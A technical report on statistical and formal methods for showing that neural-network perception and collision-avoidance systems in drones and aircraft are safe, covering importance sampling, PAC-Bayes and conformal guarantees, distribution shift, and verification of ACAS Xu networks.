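If failures are concentrated in rare conditions, simulating each condition as often as it occurs wastes most of the runs. With importance sampling, testers deliberately simulate the dangerous conditions more often and then correct for it. They draw situations from a distribution Q of their own choosing and count each failure with a weight:

p ≈ (1 ÷ n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)

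I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose dust is present in 1% of emergencies, and the network fails on 2% of landings in dust and almost never otherwise. In 10,000 landings drawn from real exposure, only about 100 would be in dust and about two would fail, which is too few for a precise estimate. If the team instead puts half of its 10,000 landings in dust, it can expect about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 2 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 5,000. Without importance sampling, the team would have to simulate about 500,000 landings to see 100 failures.

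The savings depend on knowing where the failures are. In the 5,000 landings without dust, each failure counts as 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or 1.98, failures, so a single one would double the estimated overall failure rate to about 1 in 2,500. Even with none, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate without dust is below about 1 in 1,670, which is three times the estimate for the whole system. The team therefore knows the failure rate in dust quite precisely, but it can't yet claim 1 in 5,000 overall.

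Every situation that can occur in use must also have some chance of being selected. Proma's 2026 experiment doesn't meet this condition because it runs only situations with a risk score above 0.7, and no weighting can recover the failure rate of situations that are never run. A tester could solve this by drawing, say, four-fifths of the runs from the high-risk situations and the rest from the whole domain. In their 2024 plan, Proma and colleagues mention importance sampling as a way to reduce real-world testing of autonomous vehicles, but they don't include it in the plan's steps.

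Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose that 1 in 10 simulated encounters brings two aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other, 1 in 10 of those within 1,000 feet, and 1 in 10 of those within 500 feet. The chance of coming within 500 feet is the product of the three, 1 in 1,000, and testers can estimate each step from a few hundred runs. According to Stefani and colleagues, Höhndorf and others have combined subset simulation with a statistical model of how operating conditions vary together, so that the runs concentrate on realistic combinations.

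### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling requires testers to know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Adaptive stress testing is a way to find out. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft, and chooses new ones at each time step. It receives a reward if the run ends in a failure and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance along the way. Over many runs, it learns to produce failures that require as little bad luck as possible. In symbols, it looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁ to x_T that ends in a failure and has the highest value of

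ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂) + … + ln P(x_T)

where each probability takes the preceding events into account. Without the penalty, the program could simply blow the drone into a wall with an impossible storm. With it, a crash after one gust of a strength that occurs 1 time in 20 scores better than a crash after three such gusts in a row, which would happen 1 time in 8,000 if the gusts were independent.

The result is an example of a fairly likely failure, which engineers can study and repair, but it isn't a failure probability. The program is designed to steer towards failures, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't measure how often the drone would fail in normal use. The probability of the best sequence doesn't give the failure probability either, because many other sequences may also end in a failure. If the program finds no failure, the drone may be safe or the search may have been poor. A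 team can use any failures the program finds to decide where to concentrate importance sampling, and then estimate the failure probability from a new set of runs.

### Testing the simulator against real flights

All these calculations give the failure probability of a simulated drone. Showing that the real drone has the same failure probability requires separate evidence. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a sequence of tests from simulation to field validation. To test the simulator as well as the drone in field flights, the team has to record the simulator's prediction for each situation before flying it.

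The York project has measurements that would suit such a test. In sample simulator runs, Imrie and colleagues recorded that the drone detected a person after 13.6 seconds and took 57.35 seconds to return home, compared with 35.1 seconds when nobody was there. They don't report any real flights for comparison. A team could fly the same route through the physical mock mine, with a mannequin in the same place, and compare the times. It would have to repeat each flight because the times vary even when nothing is wrong.

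A person detector needs a further comparison, because its input is an image. YOLO was trained on photographs, but the simulator shows it computer-generated people under computer-generated light, and these may be easier or harder to detect than a real miner in dusty clothes. The team can take real and simulated pictures from the same positions and compare which people the detector misses. If it misses 2% of the simulated people and 10% of the real ones, the simulator greatly underestimates how often the detector misses people, even if the simulated drone moves exactly as the real one does.

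It is much harder to show that a simulator predicts rare failures correctly. Let d be the probability that the drone fails in a real situation although it passes in the simulated copy. Then

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + d

A million simulated runs without a failure can make p(simulated) negligible, but they don't reduce d. To show with 95% confidence, by flight tests alone, that d is at most 1 in 500, the team needs 1,497 real flights without such a disagreement. The same flights would have shown directly that the drone fails on at most 1 in 500 demands, so on purely statistical grounds the simulator hasn't reduced the number of real flights needed.

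Simulation can reduce the number of real flights only if there are other reasons to trust it, such as well-understood physics or close agreement on quantities that the team can measure on every flight. Stopping distance and the distance at which the drone first detects a person are useful for this because even 50 flights give 50 measurements of each. The team can also compare failure rates in conditions where failures are common. Suppose the simulator predicts that the detector misses 30% of people at dusk, and the detector misses 31 in 100 independent real trials. The true rate is then probably between about 22% and 41%, which supports the simulator at dusk. Using the simulator for rare failures in daylight assumes that they have similar causes. The team should check that assumption by examining every real failure it can find and trying to reproduce it in the simulator.

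## Using statistical guarantees from machine learning

Testers need a formula to turn the number of failures in simulations or test flights into a claim about safety. Machine learning researchers have developed their own formulas, which convert a network's results on sample data into a limit on its errors with a stated confidence. Some can be used with the training data as evidence, which could save a manufacturer a separate test campaign. But they are all valid only if future flights resemble the sample data.

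### Bounds based on the size of a network

Training fits a network's weights to the training images, so the network usually makes more errors on new images than on those. The difference is called the generalisation gap, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit on it. The simplest bound counts the networks that training could have produced. If there are H of them and N independent training examples, then with confidence 1 − δ

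true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2N)

The bound includes the term ln H because the network is chosen after seeing the data. With enough candidates, some will fit the examples by luck, and the bound has to hold for those too.

Suppose a landing-site network has one million weights of 32 bits each. H is then 2 to the power of 32 million, and ln H is about 22 million. With 10,000 training images, the bound allows the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by up to 33.3, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 111 billion independent images. More refined bounds measure a network's flexibility instead of counting possibilities, but Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, note that the classical ones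 are often uninformative for neural networks too.

The problem disappears if the team finalizes the network first and then tests it on 10,000 fresh images. H is then 1, and the margin at 95% confidence is 0.012.

Aviation regulators have looked into these bounds. In 2020, EASA published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autopilots. It introduced a W-shaped development cycle, which extends the usual software process with steps for managing data, training the network and checking the result. According to Aviation Today (2021), it established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics is technically feasible. Showing feasibility falls well short of establishing a failure rate, and EASA says the project relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case. A second, ten-month project with Daedalean developed the process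 further and covered topics the first had left out.

EASA then commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions with ACAS Xu, a system for drones. *MLEAP Final report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concludes that some bounds are precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. It also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better score can perform worse on new data. Detectors that find people in camera images are usually deep networks, so these bounds are of little use for them.

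### PAC-Bayes bounds and a real drone

PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, charge for how far training moves the choice of network, not for how many networks exist. Before looking at the data, engineers choose a probability distribution over possible networks, the prior. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, which favours networks that did well. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the idea to robots. With confidence 1 − δ,

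true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((D + ln(2√N ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N)

Both failure rates are averages over networks drawn from the posterior. N is the number of training environments, such as obstacle courses, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between posterior and prior. If the prior gives good networks high probability, D can be small even for a network with millions of weights.

The researchers tried this on a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone, in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. It flew at 2 metres per second and had to avoid large cylinders for five seconds and land safely. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion capture system tracked everything in the area and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. Training weighed 100 settings of a simple steering rule against each other in simulation. The paper also reports results for a simulated ground robot and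 a simulated arm, all with guarantees at 99% confidence:

| Task | Training set | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flies between obstacles | 1,000 simulated courses | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights |
| Ground robot drives between obstacles | 100 simulated courses | 77.6% | 92.5% in simulation |
| Arm grasps objects, using a neural network | 2,000 simulated objects | 70.6% | 82.0% in simulation |

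The guarantee covers only the simulated drone. The 20 real flights agree with it but can't confirm it, because 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. The drone's steering rule was also far simpler than a neural network. The arm did use a neural network, but it has the weakest guarantee in the table.

A guaranteed success rate of 88.6% allows about 1 failure in 9, far more than the 1 in 500 required over the suburb. Majumdar and colleagues calculate their final figures with a tighter version of the bound. Even in the best case, with no failures in training and D equal to zero, that version needs about 3,900 environments to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 500 at 95% confidence, while a plain test needs 1,497. PAC-Bayes is worthwhile when training environments are easy to produce and the team also wants to use them as evidence, but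 it doesn't reduce the number of cases required.

Regulators may also dislike a guarantee about an average over randomly drawn networks. Farid and colleagues use a version of the guarantee that applies to a single network, drawn once and then kept. With 10,000 environments and 99% confidence, its margin is at least 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the average. They needed another 10,000 environments to train a good prior.

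*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) applies the method to a neural network that predicts from depth images whether the same model of drone is about to crash. If it predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands. The researchers again used 10,000 simulated environments for the prior and 10,000 for the bound. With randomly placed obstacles, the bound on wrong predictions was 12.8%, and the predictor was wrong in 1 of 15 real trials. With extra obstacles hidden behind others, the bound was 15.4%, and the predictor was wrong in 2 of 15. All three errors were false alarms, and the predictor recognised all 11 flights that would have ended in a crash. But because there were only 11 such flights, the predictor could still miss up to 24% of crashes at 95% confidence.

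The paper also shows that a predictor can meet a bound on total errors, like accuracy per pixel, and still miss the rare failures that matter most. In a simple example, once successes make up 87.5% of cases, the predictor with the fewest total errors never warns of a failure. The researchers therefore derive separate bounds for missed crashes and false alarms. The bound on missed crashes depends mainly on how many crashes the data contain, so it is hard to obtain for a drone that seldom crashes.

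### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network as it is and adds an error margin to its output. Suppose a network reports where the nearest person is standing, and the drone has to know how far to stay from that point. The team makes n calibration landings that played no part in training, measures the position error in each, and sorts the errors by size. For a margin that the next error exceeds with a probability of at most α, it takes the error in position

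k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If the next landing comes from the same source as the n calibration landings, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 errors. With 99 calibration landings, the new error has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest, so the largest calibration error serves as a 99% margin.

This 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, but the team has only one. In a toy problem from *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* with a target error rate of 5%, conformal prediction met the target on average, but many of the individual predictors missed it. The margin from 99 landings covers less than 99% of future errors only if all 99 calibration errors fall below the value that 99% of errors stay under, which has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%.

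To reduce this risk to 5%, the team needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299. This is also the number of landings without a failure that a plain test needs to show a limit of 1 in 100, and the equation is the same. If the team uses the second-largest error instead, it needs 473 landings, just as in a test that allows one failure. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* calls it "non-trivial" to reduce the share of bad predictors, but for a single margin it only takes more calibration data.

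The conformal method is in effect a zero-failure test in which the team sets the error limit afterwards, just large enough for every landing to pass. Unlike a test with a fixed limit of two metres, it cannot fail, but a poor network gets a large margin. If the largest of the 299 errors is 40 metres, the drone has to stay 40 metres away from everyone it detects, and it may find nowhere to land in a suburb. If the network misses a person altogether, there is no reported position to put a margin around, so the team has to record an infinite error. One such miss among the 299 landings makes the margin infinite. The method therefore works well when the network reports inaccurate positions but badly when it misses people, which is the most important error here.

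The calibration cases also have to be independent, so 299 successive camera frames don't count as 299 cases. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) handles this by counting whole trials, each with newly placed obstacles and a new start and goal. The samples within a trial may be correlated, but the guarantee depends on the number of trials.

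### Uncertainty wrappers

A single limit for all flights may hide large differences between them. Galibert and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed in a system with 95% accuracy. Uncertainty wrappers, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, give a separate limit for each kind of situation. The wrapper is a program around the network that doesn't need to know how the network works. A decision tree sorts the calibration cases by conditions that the drone can measure in flight, such as brightness or blur, and the wrapper calculates an upper limit on the failure rate in each group. With invented figures:

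| Condition | Calibration landings | Failures | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Low sun | 200 | 2 | 3.1% |
| Dust | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |

In an emergency, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's limit along with the network's output. The flight software can then accept a landing spot on a clear day and reject the same spot in dust. Dust has the highest limit, even though the network never failed in it, because 30 landings are very little evidence. The confidence that all three limits are correct could be as low as 85%.

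Each limit still applies only to the average within its group, so a tree with no branch for ground surface would give a limit of 0.3% on a clear day, even over pale gravel where the network always fails. More groups would help, but each needs its own landings, as with the cells of a test grid.

The wrapper also estimates the probability that the drone is outside the conditions for which the engineers calibrated it. If the limit for the group is u and this probability is s, the combined limit is

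1 − (1 − u)(1 − s)

With u at 0.3% and s at 5%, the result is 5.3%, nearly all of it from s. Counting unfamiliar conditions as failures is sensible, but the calibration data can't provide a reliable value for s because they contain no examples of what the engineers failed to anticipate.

### A new season or a new city

The formulas so far assume that calibration cases and future flights come from the same distribution. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, calls the way the data arise central to any meaningful PAC-Bayes guarantee. A change of season shows why. Suppose that a landing-site network fails on 1 in 5,000 landings over bare ground and on 1 in 20 over snow. The team calibrates it in summer, completes 1,497 landings without a failure and correctly claims at most 1 failure in 500, with 95% confidence. In winter, 40% of emergencies happen over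 snow, and the failure rate becomes

0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020

or 1 in 50, the same as for unguided landings over the suburb. Another million landings in summer would make the summer figure more precise and leave the winter figure just as wrong.

A conformal margin can also cover a smaller share of errors in a new city. Suppose that position errors follow a normal distribution and that a margin of two metres covers 99% of them in the first city. If taller buildings and deeper shadows make typical errors 50% larger in a second city, the share of errors outside the margin rises from 1% to almost 9%.

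A measured change in conditions can also push the failure rate above the guaranteed bound. Majumdar and colleagues trained their simulated ground robot among obstacles of various sizes and tested it among obstacles averaging 11 centimetres larger in radius. With 5,000 training courses, the standard bound on the failure rate was 7.0% for the original obstacles, but the robot failed on about 8.2% of courses with the larger ones. The comparison is only approximate because the two figures come from separately trained controllers.

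Farid and colleagues changed the wind instead. They flew a Parrot Swing through the same kind of obstacle course with a fan blowing at up to about 5 metres per second. The depth images contained no sign of the wind, but at full strength the drone's results were bad enough for the researchers to conclude that their bound no longer applied. The test compares the average cost of n new flights, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the guaranteed limit, and detects a shift if

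average cost − √(ln(1/δ′) ÷ 2n) > guaranteed limit

where δ′ is the chance of error allowed for the new flights. With ten flights and δ′ at 4%, the square root is 0.40. If the limit is a failure rate of 11.4%, as for the drone of Majumdar and colleagues, at least six of the ten flights have to fail before the test detects anything. It can therefore expose a very harmful shift, but its silence after ten flights says little about whether the guarantee still holds.

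### Guarantees that allow for a shift

One way to deal with a shift is to assume a limit on its size. Majumdar and colleagues derive a bound on the failure rate that holds for every distribution within a stated Kullback-Leibler divergence of the training distribution. For the larger obstacles, the divergence was 0.082. With 5,000 training courses, allowing for this shift raised the bound from 7.0% to 19.7%, while the true failure rate was about 8.2%.

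The effect is far greater for a strict limit. If the failure rate under the old distribution is p and the divergence is at most B, the worst possible new rate is the largest q for which

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B

With p at 1 in 500 and B at 0.082, q is about 1 in 25, which is worse than landing unguided over the suburb. Stefani and colleagues would rate a test campaign's match with real use as excellent if the divergence were below 0.05, but even a divergence of 0.05 allows q to reach 1 in 35. To keep q under 1 in 250, the divergence has to stay below about 0.0008, which seems very hard to demonstrate for camera images over a town.

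A second approach, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that are more common in the new conditions. It assumes that the team knows how much more common these cases are and that the network makes the same errors in a given situation as before. It can't help if the calibration data contain no such cases. Suppose that 15 of the 1,497 calibration landings, or 1%, were over snow. If 40% of winter emergencies involve snow, each of these landings has to count 40 times. Fifteen landings without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% over snow, which by itself could add 7 percentage points to the winter failure rate.

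Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the distribution and corrects the margin during use. After each demand, the software updates the error rate αₜ that it uses to choose the margin:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a small step, and eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each error that exceeds the margin widens the next one. Over a long period, the share of errors outside the margin approaches the target however the conditions change. With a target of 1% and a step of 0.005, guaranteeing an average of at most 2% takes about 20,000 demands. A larger step shortens this but makes the margin swing more widely. Such a method could suit a detect-and-avoid function that predicts another aircraft's position several times a second and can soon check each prediction against the actual position. It doesn't suit emergency landings.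 At one emergency in 10,000 flight hours, 20,000 demands would take 200 million hours, and the margin would widen only after a landing had already gone wrong.

Recent work on PAC-Bayes mostly relaxes other assumptions. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the basic bound requires independent data and losses with a fixed maximum, and that learning by trial and error typically violates both. It describes an extension to losses without a maximum, which helps with long missions but not with a new city. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) presents neural network controllers whose structure, rather than the sample, ensures that the controlled system stays stable. The paper's limit on the controller's cost still comes from a finite dataset, so it is only as relevant as that dataset.

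### Whether this refutes the York claim

Taken literally, these results contradict the York claim. Years before 2024, Majumdar and colleagues specified a confidence of 99% and derived a success rate of 88.6% for a drone that avoids obstacles. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* did something similar for a neural network that triggers an emergency landing. Researchers have therefore already used such a method for a specified level of about 1 failure in 10 and an operational design domain consisting of a netted area with cylinders.

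However, the researchers controlled the distribution in these experiments. They wrote the program that placed the simulated obstacles, and Farid and colleagues then put real obstacles at positions generated by the same program. Nobody has such a program for emergencies over a town. The formulas therefore replace the task of showing that the network works with the harder task of showing that the data represent real emergencies. Galibert and colleagues tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and found that all of them are "fuzzy" and need expert analysis. They conclude that generalisation bounds rest on assumptions about data quality and recommend supplementing them with hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction, although conformal prediction makes much the same assumptions.

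Plain testing has this weakness too, since staged landings also have to resemble real ones, so these methods don't change which targets can be met. They need at least as many independent cases as a plain test for the same limit. However, they can add a margin that the flight software can use, a separate limit for dust, or evidence from training environments.

An applicant who relies on any of them should therefore document how the calibration landings were collected. The guarantee covers only the operation that those landings represent. If the operator expands to a second city, the safest course is to calibrate again there with a full set of new landings.

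## Proving properties of a neural network

All the methods so far rely on samples, so a network that passes 1,497 landings may still fail the next one. Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. An engineer specifies a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y, and a program called a solver checks the statement

if x is in X, then f(x) is not in Y

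where f(x) is the network's output for the input x. The solver either proves the statement or returns a counterexample, which is an input from X that leads to a forbidden output. On a hard problem, it may also run out of time.

### A small proof by hand

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. Consider an invented network whose input x is the sideways position of another aircraft, from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right. Two hidden units, a and b, feed an alarm score y:

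a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = 2 − a − b

Suppose the score has to stay above 0.5 for every x from −1 to 1. The simplest way to check this is with interval bounds, which carry the range of possible values from one layer to the next. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. The lower bound of 0 is below 0.5, so this check doesn't prove that the score stays above 0.5. No input actually gives a score of 0, because a reaches 1 only at the far right of the range and b only at the far left, but interval bounds ignore this connection between a and b.

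The solver can avoid this by splitting the inputs at zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y lies between 1 and 2. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y again lies between 1 and 2. The two cases cover every input, so the score is always above 0.5. If the requirement had been a score above 1.2, the solver could have returned the counterexample x = 1, where the score is 1.

Each hidden unit can be on or off, so verifying a network with n units may mean checking as many as 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a useful solver has to avoid checking most of them.

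### How a table became 45 networks

Researchers often test solvers on networks derived from ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. To find the best advice for millions of situations, its developers scored each option in advance and stored the scores in a table. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The five options are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

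The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a version with 180 times fewer entries, which still took up more than 2 gigabytes. They wanted less than 120 megabytes so that the system could run on existing avionics, since certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A neural network trained to reproduce the table's scores needed only 2.4 megabytes and did better than the table on most measures in simulation. But even with a training method designed to preserve the table's advice, the network kept only 90 to 94% of the turns.

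The developers later divided the work among 45 networks with 300 hidden units each, one for each combination of five previous answers and nine time values. An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but these networks also give answers for all the inputs between those entries.

### What Reluplex proved, and how solvers have improved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that could handle these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. The solver temporarily lets hidden units break the on-or-off rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

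The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "Clear of conflict" keeps a good score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| 3: The network never answers "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
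| 7: The network never advises a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | Ran out of time on the one network tested | not reported |
| 8: After a weak left turn, with a large height difference, it advises only another weak left or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample on the one network tested | 11 hours |

The completed checks for all ten properties took about ten days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, so although the Reluplex team kept the rounding error small, it could not guarantee that every proof was correct.

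Solvers are now much faster. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for all the networks to which they apply. For property 1, these should include the four networks on which Reluplex failed. Three other tools took an average of 0.16 to 5.9 seconds per network to bound the outputs for property 1, but such bounds can be too loose to prove the property, as in the small example.

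*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual solver competition in which each of 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds. The organisers also test the solvers themselves with a set of problems in which every property has a hidden counterexample, so a solver that reports a proof probably has a bug. An applicant who relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that the solver works.

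### From one answer to a whole encounter

Proving Property 3 shows that the network advises a turn, but not that the turn prevents a collision. Closed-loop verification also covers the movement of the aircraft and the network's later advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this for the full range of speeds and directions. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

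They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they could run the network on every possible input. They then worked backwards from every situation in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other. For each, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the network's advice would have led there. If every path traced back this way reaches a point with no possible earlier positions, the rounded system is safe. If a path leads back to a point outside the system's range of about 18.5 kilometres, an ordinary encounter can end in a near collision. The researchers then replayed any such encounter without rounding.

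The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in these encounters too. In one of them, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path, and the network turned it back.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. The original system failed again at 964 feet per second. The proof is of no use for a delivery drone with a top speed of 25 metres per second, because it starts at 1,000 feet per second, or about 305 metres per second. Such a drone is slower than the speeds the networks were intended for. The analysis also checks for near collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second could pass through the whole danger zone between checks.

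Bak and Tran compared their backward search with random simulation, running 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. With both aircraft at the same height, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision, or about 1 in 88,000. When their height difference was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about 1 in 21 million. None of the simulated near collisions involved a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

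The backward search is clearly better at finding rare failures, but it doesn't measure how rare they are. A single counterexample disproves the claim that the system never fails, yet the system might still fail on fewer than 1 in 500 demands. The simulated rates don't show whether it does, because the researchers spread the encounters evenly over the operating range instead of matching them to real traffic.

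### Keeping the table exact

Engineers can also store the network's known errors and correct them in flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They ran the network on every point in the original table and, wherever it was wrong, stored the correct answer in a smaller table. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the network and smaller table together matched the original table at every point. Together they were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

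This guarantee covers only the points in the table, not those between them, and it doesn't show that the table's advice is safe. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

The network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the table into a diagram of yes-or-no decisions that preserves every answer exactly and is easier to verify. Both approaches need a table that specifies the right answers in advance, and no such table exists for finding people or aircraft in camera images.

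### Why camera images are harder

An engineer can write "the other aircraft is less than 1,000 metres away" as an inequality, but cannot define "there is an aircraft in this image" in terms of pixels in the same way. Even at a size of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, most of them meaningless noise.

Researchers therefore often prove local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. The 2025 solver competition included a problem of this kind for a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, with images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Such a proof covers slight noise in the original picture, but not the same street at dusk or a person who turns around. If the detector misses someone in the original picture, the proof may only show that it also misses them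 in the slightly altered versions.

Local robustness also leaves out what happens over time. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a search that found sequences of image disturbances causing a network to steer an aircraft off a taxiway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) tries to get around the missing definition for a similar aircraft, which taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. The researchers trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and the other two allow for variations such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They then connected the generator to the steering network, reducing the problem from 128 pixel inputs to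 four inputs.

They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and used a solver to find the range of steering commands the network could give in each. From these ranges, they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and approach the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator could produce.

This is a closed-loop proof for a network that uses images, but it covers only the images the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof doesn't cover a wet runway or one with a vehicle on it unless the generator happens to produce such images. A poor generator can make the proof easier by producing too little variety, and one of those the team tried showed signs of this. To check the generator, the researchers measured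 how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. This can reveal variety in the training data that the generator misses, but not conditions that the data left out.

Later work has made the analysis more precise. In a test reported in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), analysing two control steps together proved the taxiing aircraft safe at three seconds, which analysing one step at a time could not do.

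### Combining a proof with a tested probability

A proof gives certainty about a mathematical model for a stated set of inputs, but the safety claim for a drone concerns the probability of harm in the real world. One way to connect the two is to assign probabilities to the inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for an ACAS Xu property, calculating upper and lower bounds on the probability that the network violates it. The bounds depend on an assumed distribution of encounters, and there is no obvious way to specify such a distribution for camera images.

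A perception contract specifies how far the network's estimate of a quantity such as position may be from the truth, and under what conditions, without describing the images. Engineers then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error is within that band, and test how often it is. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

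*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The analysis produces testable contracts for the conditions in which each can complete its task safely. It can also identify conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a low sun, which engineers can then exclude from the operational design domain or test separately. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reports a related application to a real quadcopter landing on a marked pad. The main source of error there was the lack of synchronisation between the camera and the motion capture system, so the error band has to cover the whole measuring system as well as the image software.

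Detect and avoid shows how the figures combine. Suppose engineers prove that a drone avoids every near collision if two conditions hold. Its camera must detect the other aircraft at least 800 metres away and then measure its direction to within 2 degrees, and the other aircraft must fly straight. For each encounter,

P(near collision) ≤ P(camera misses the contract) + P(other aircraft turns)

A team then tests the camera in 299 independent, representative encounters, and it meets the contract throughout every one. The team can be 95% confident that the camera fails to meet the contract in at most 1 in 100 encounters. If every aircraft flew straight and 1 in 10 encounters would end in a near collision without the system, the risk ratio would be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 0.10.

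But if other aircraft turn in 1 in 20 encounters, the bound on near collisions rises to 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.06, and the bound on the risk ratio rises to 0.60, twice the limit of 0.30 in the 2020 standard for aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The drone may avoid most turning aircraft, but the proof doesn't cover them. More camera tests would hardly lower the bound, because most of it comes from the assumption that other aircraft fly straight. The engineers would have to extend the proof to turning aircraft or test those encounters separately.

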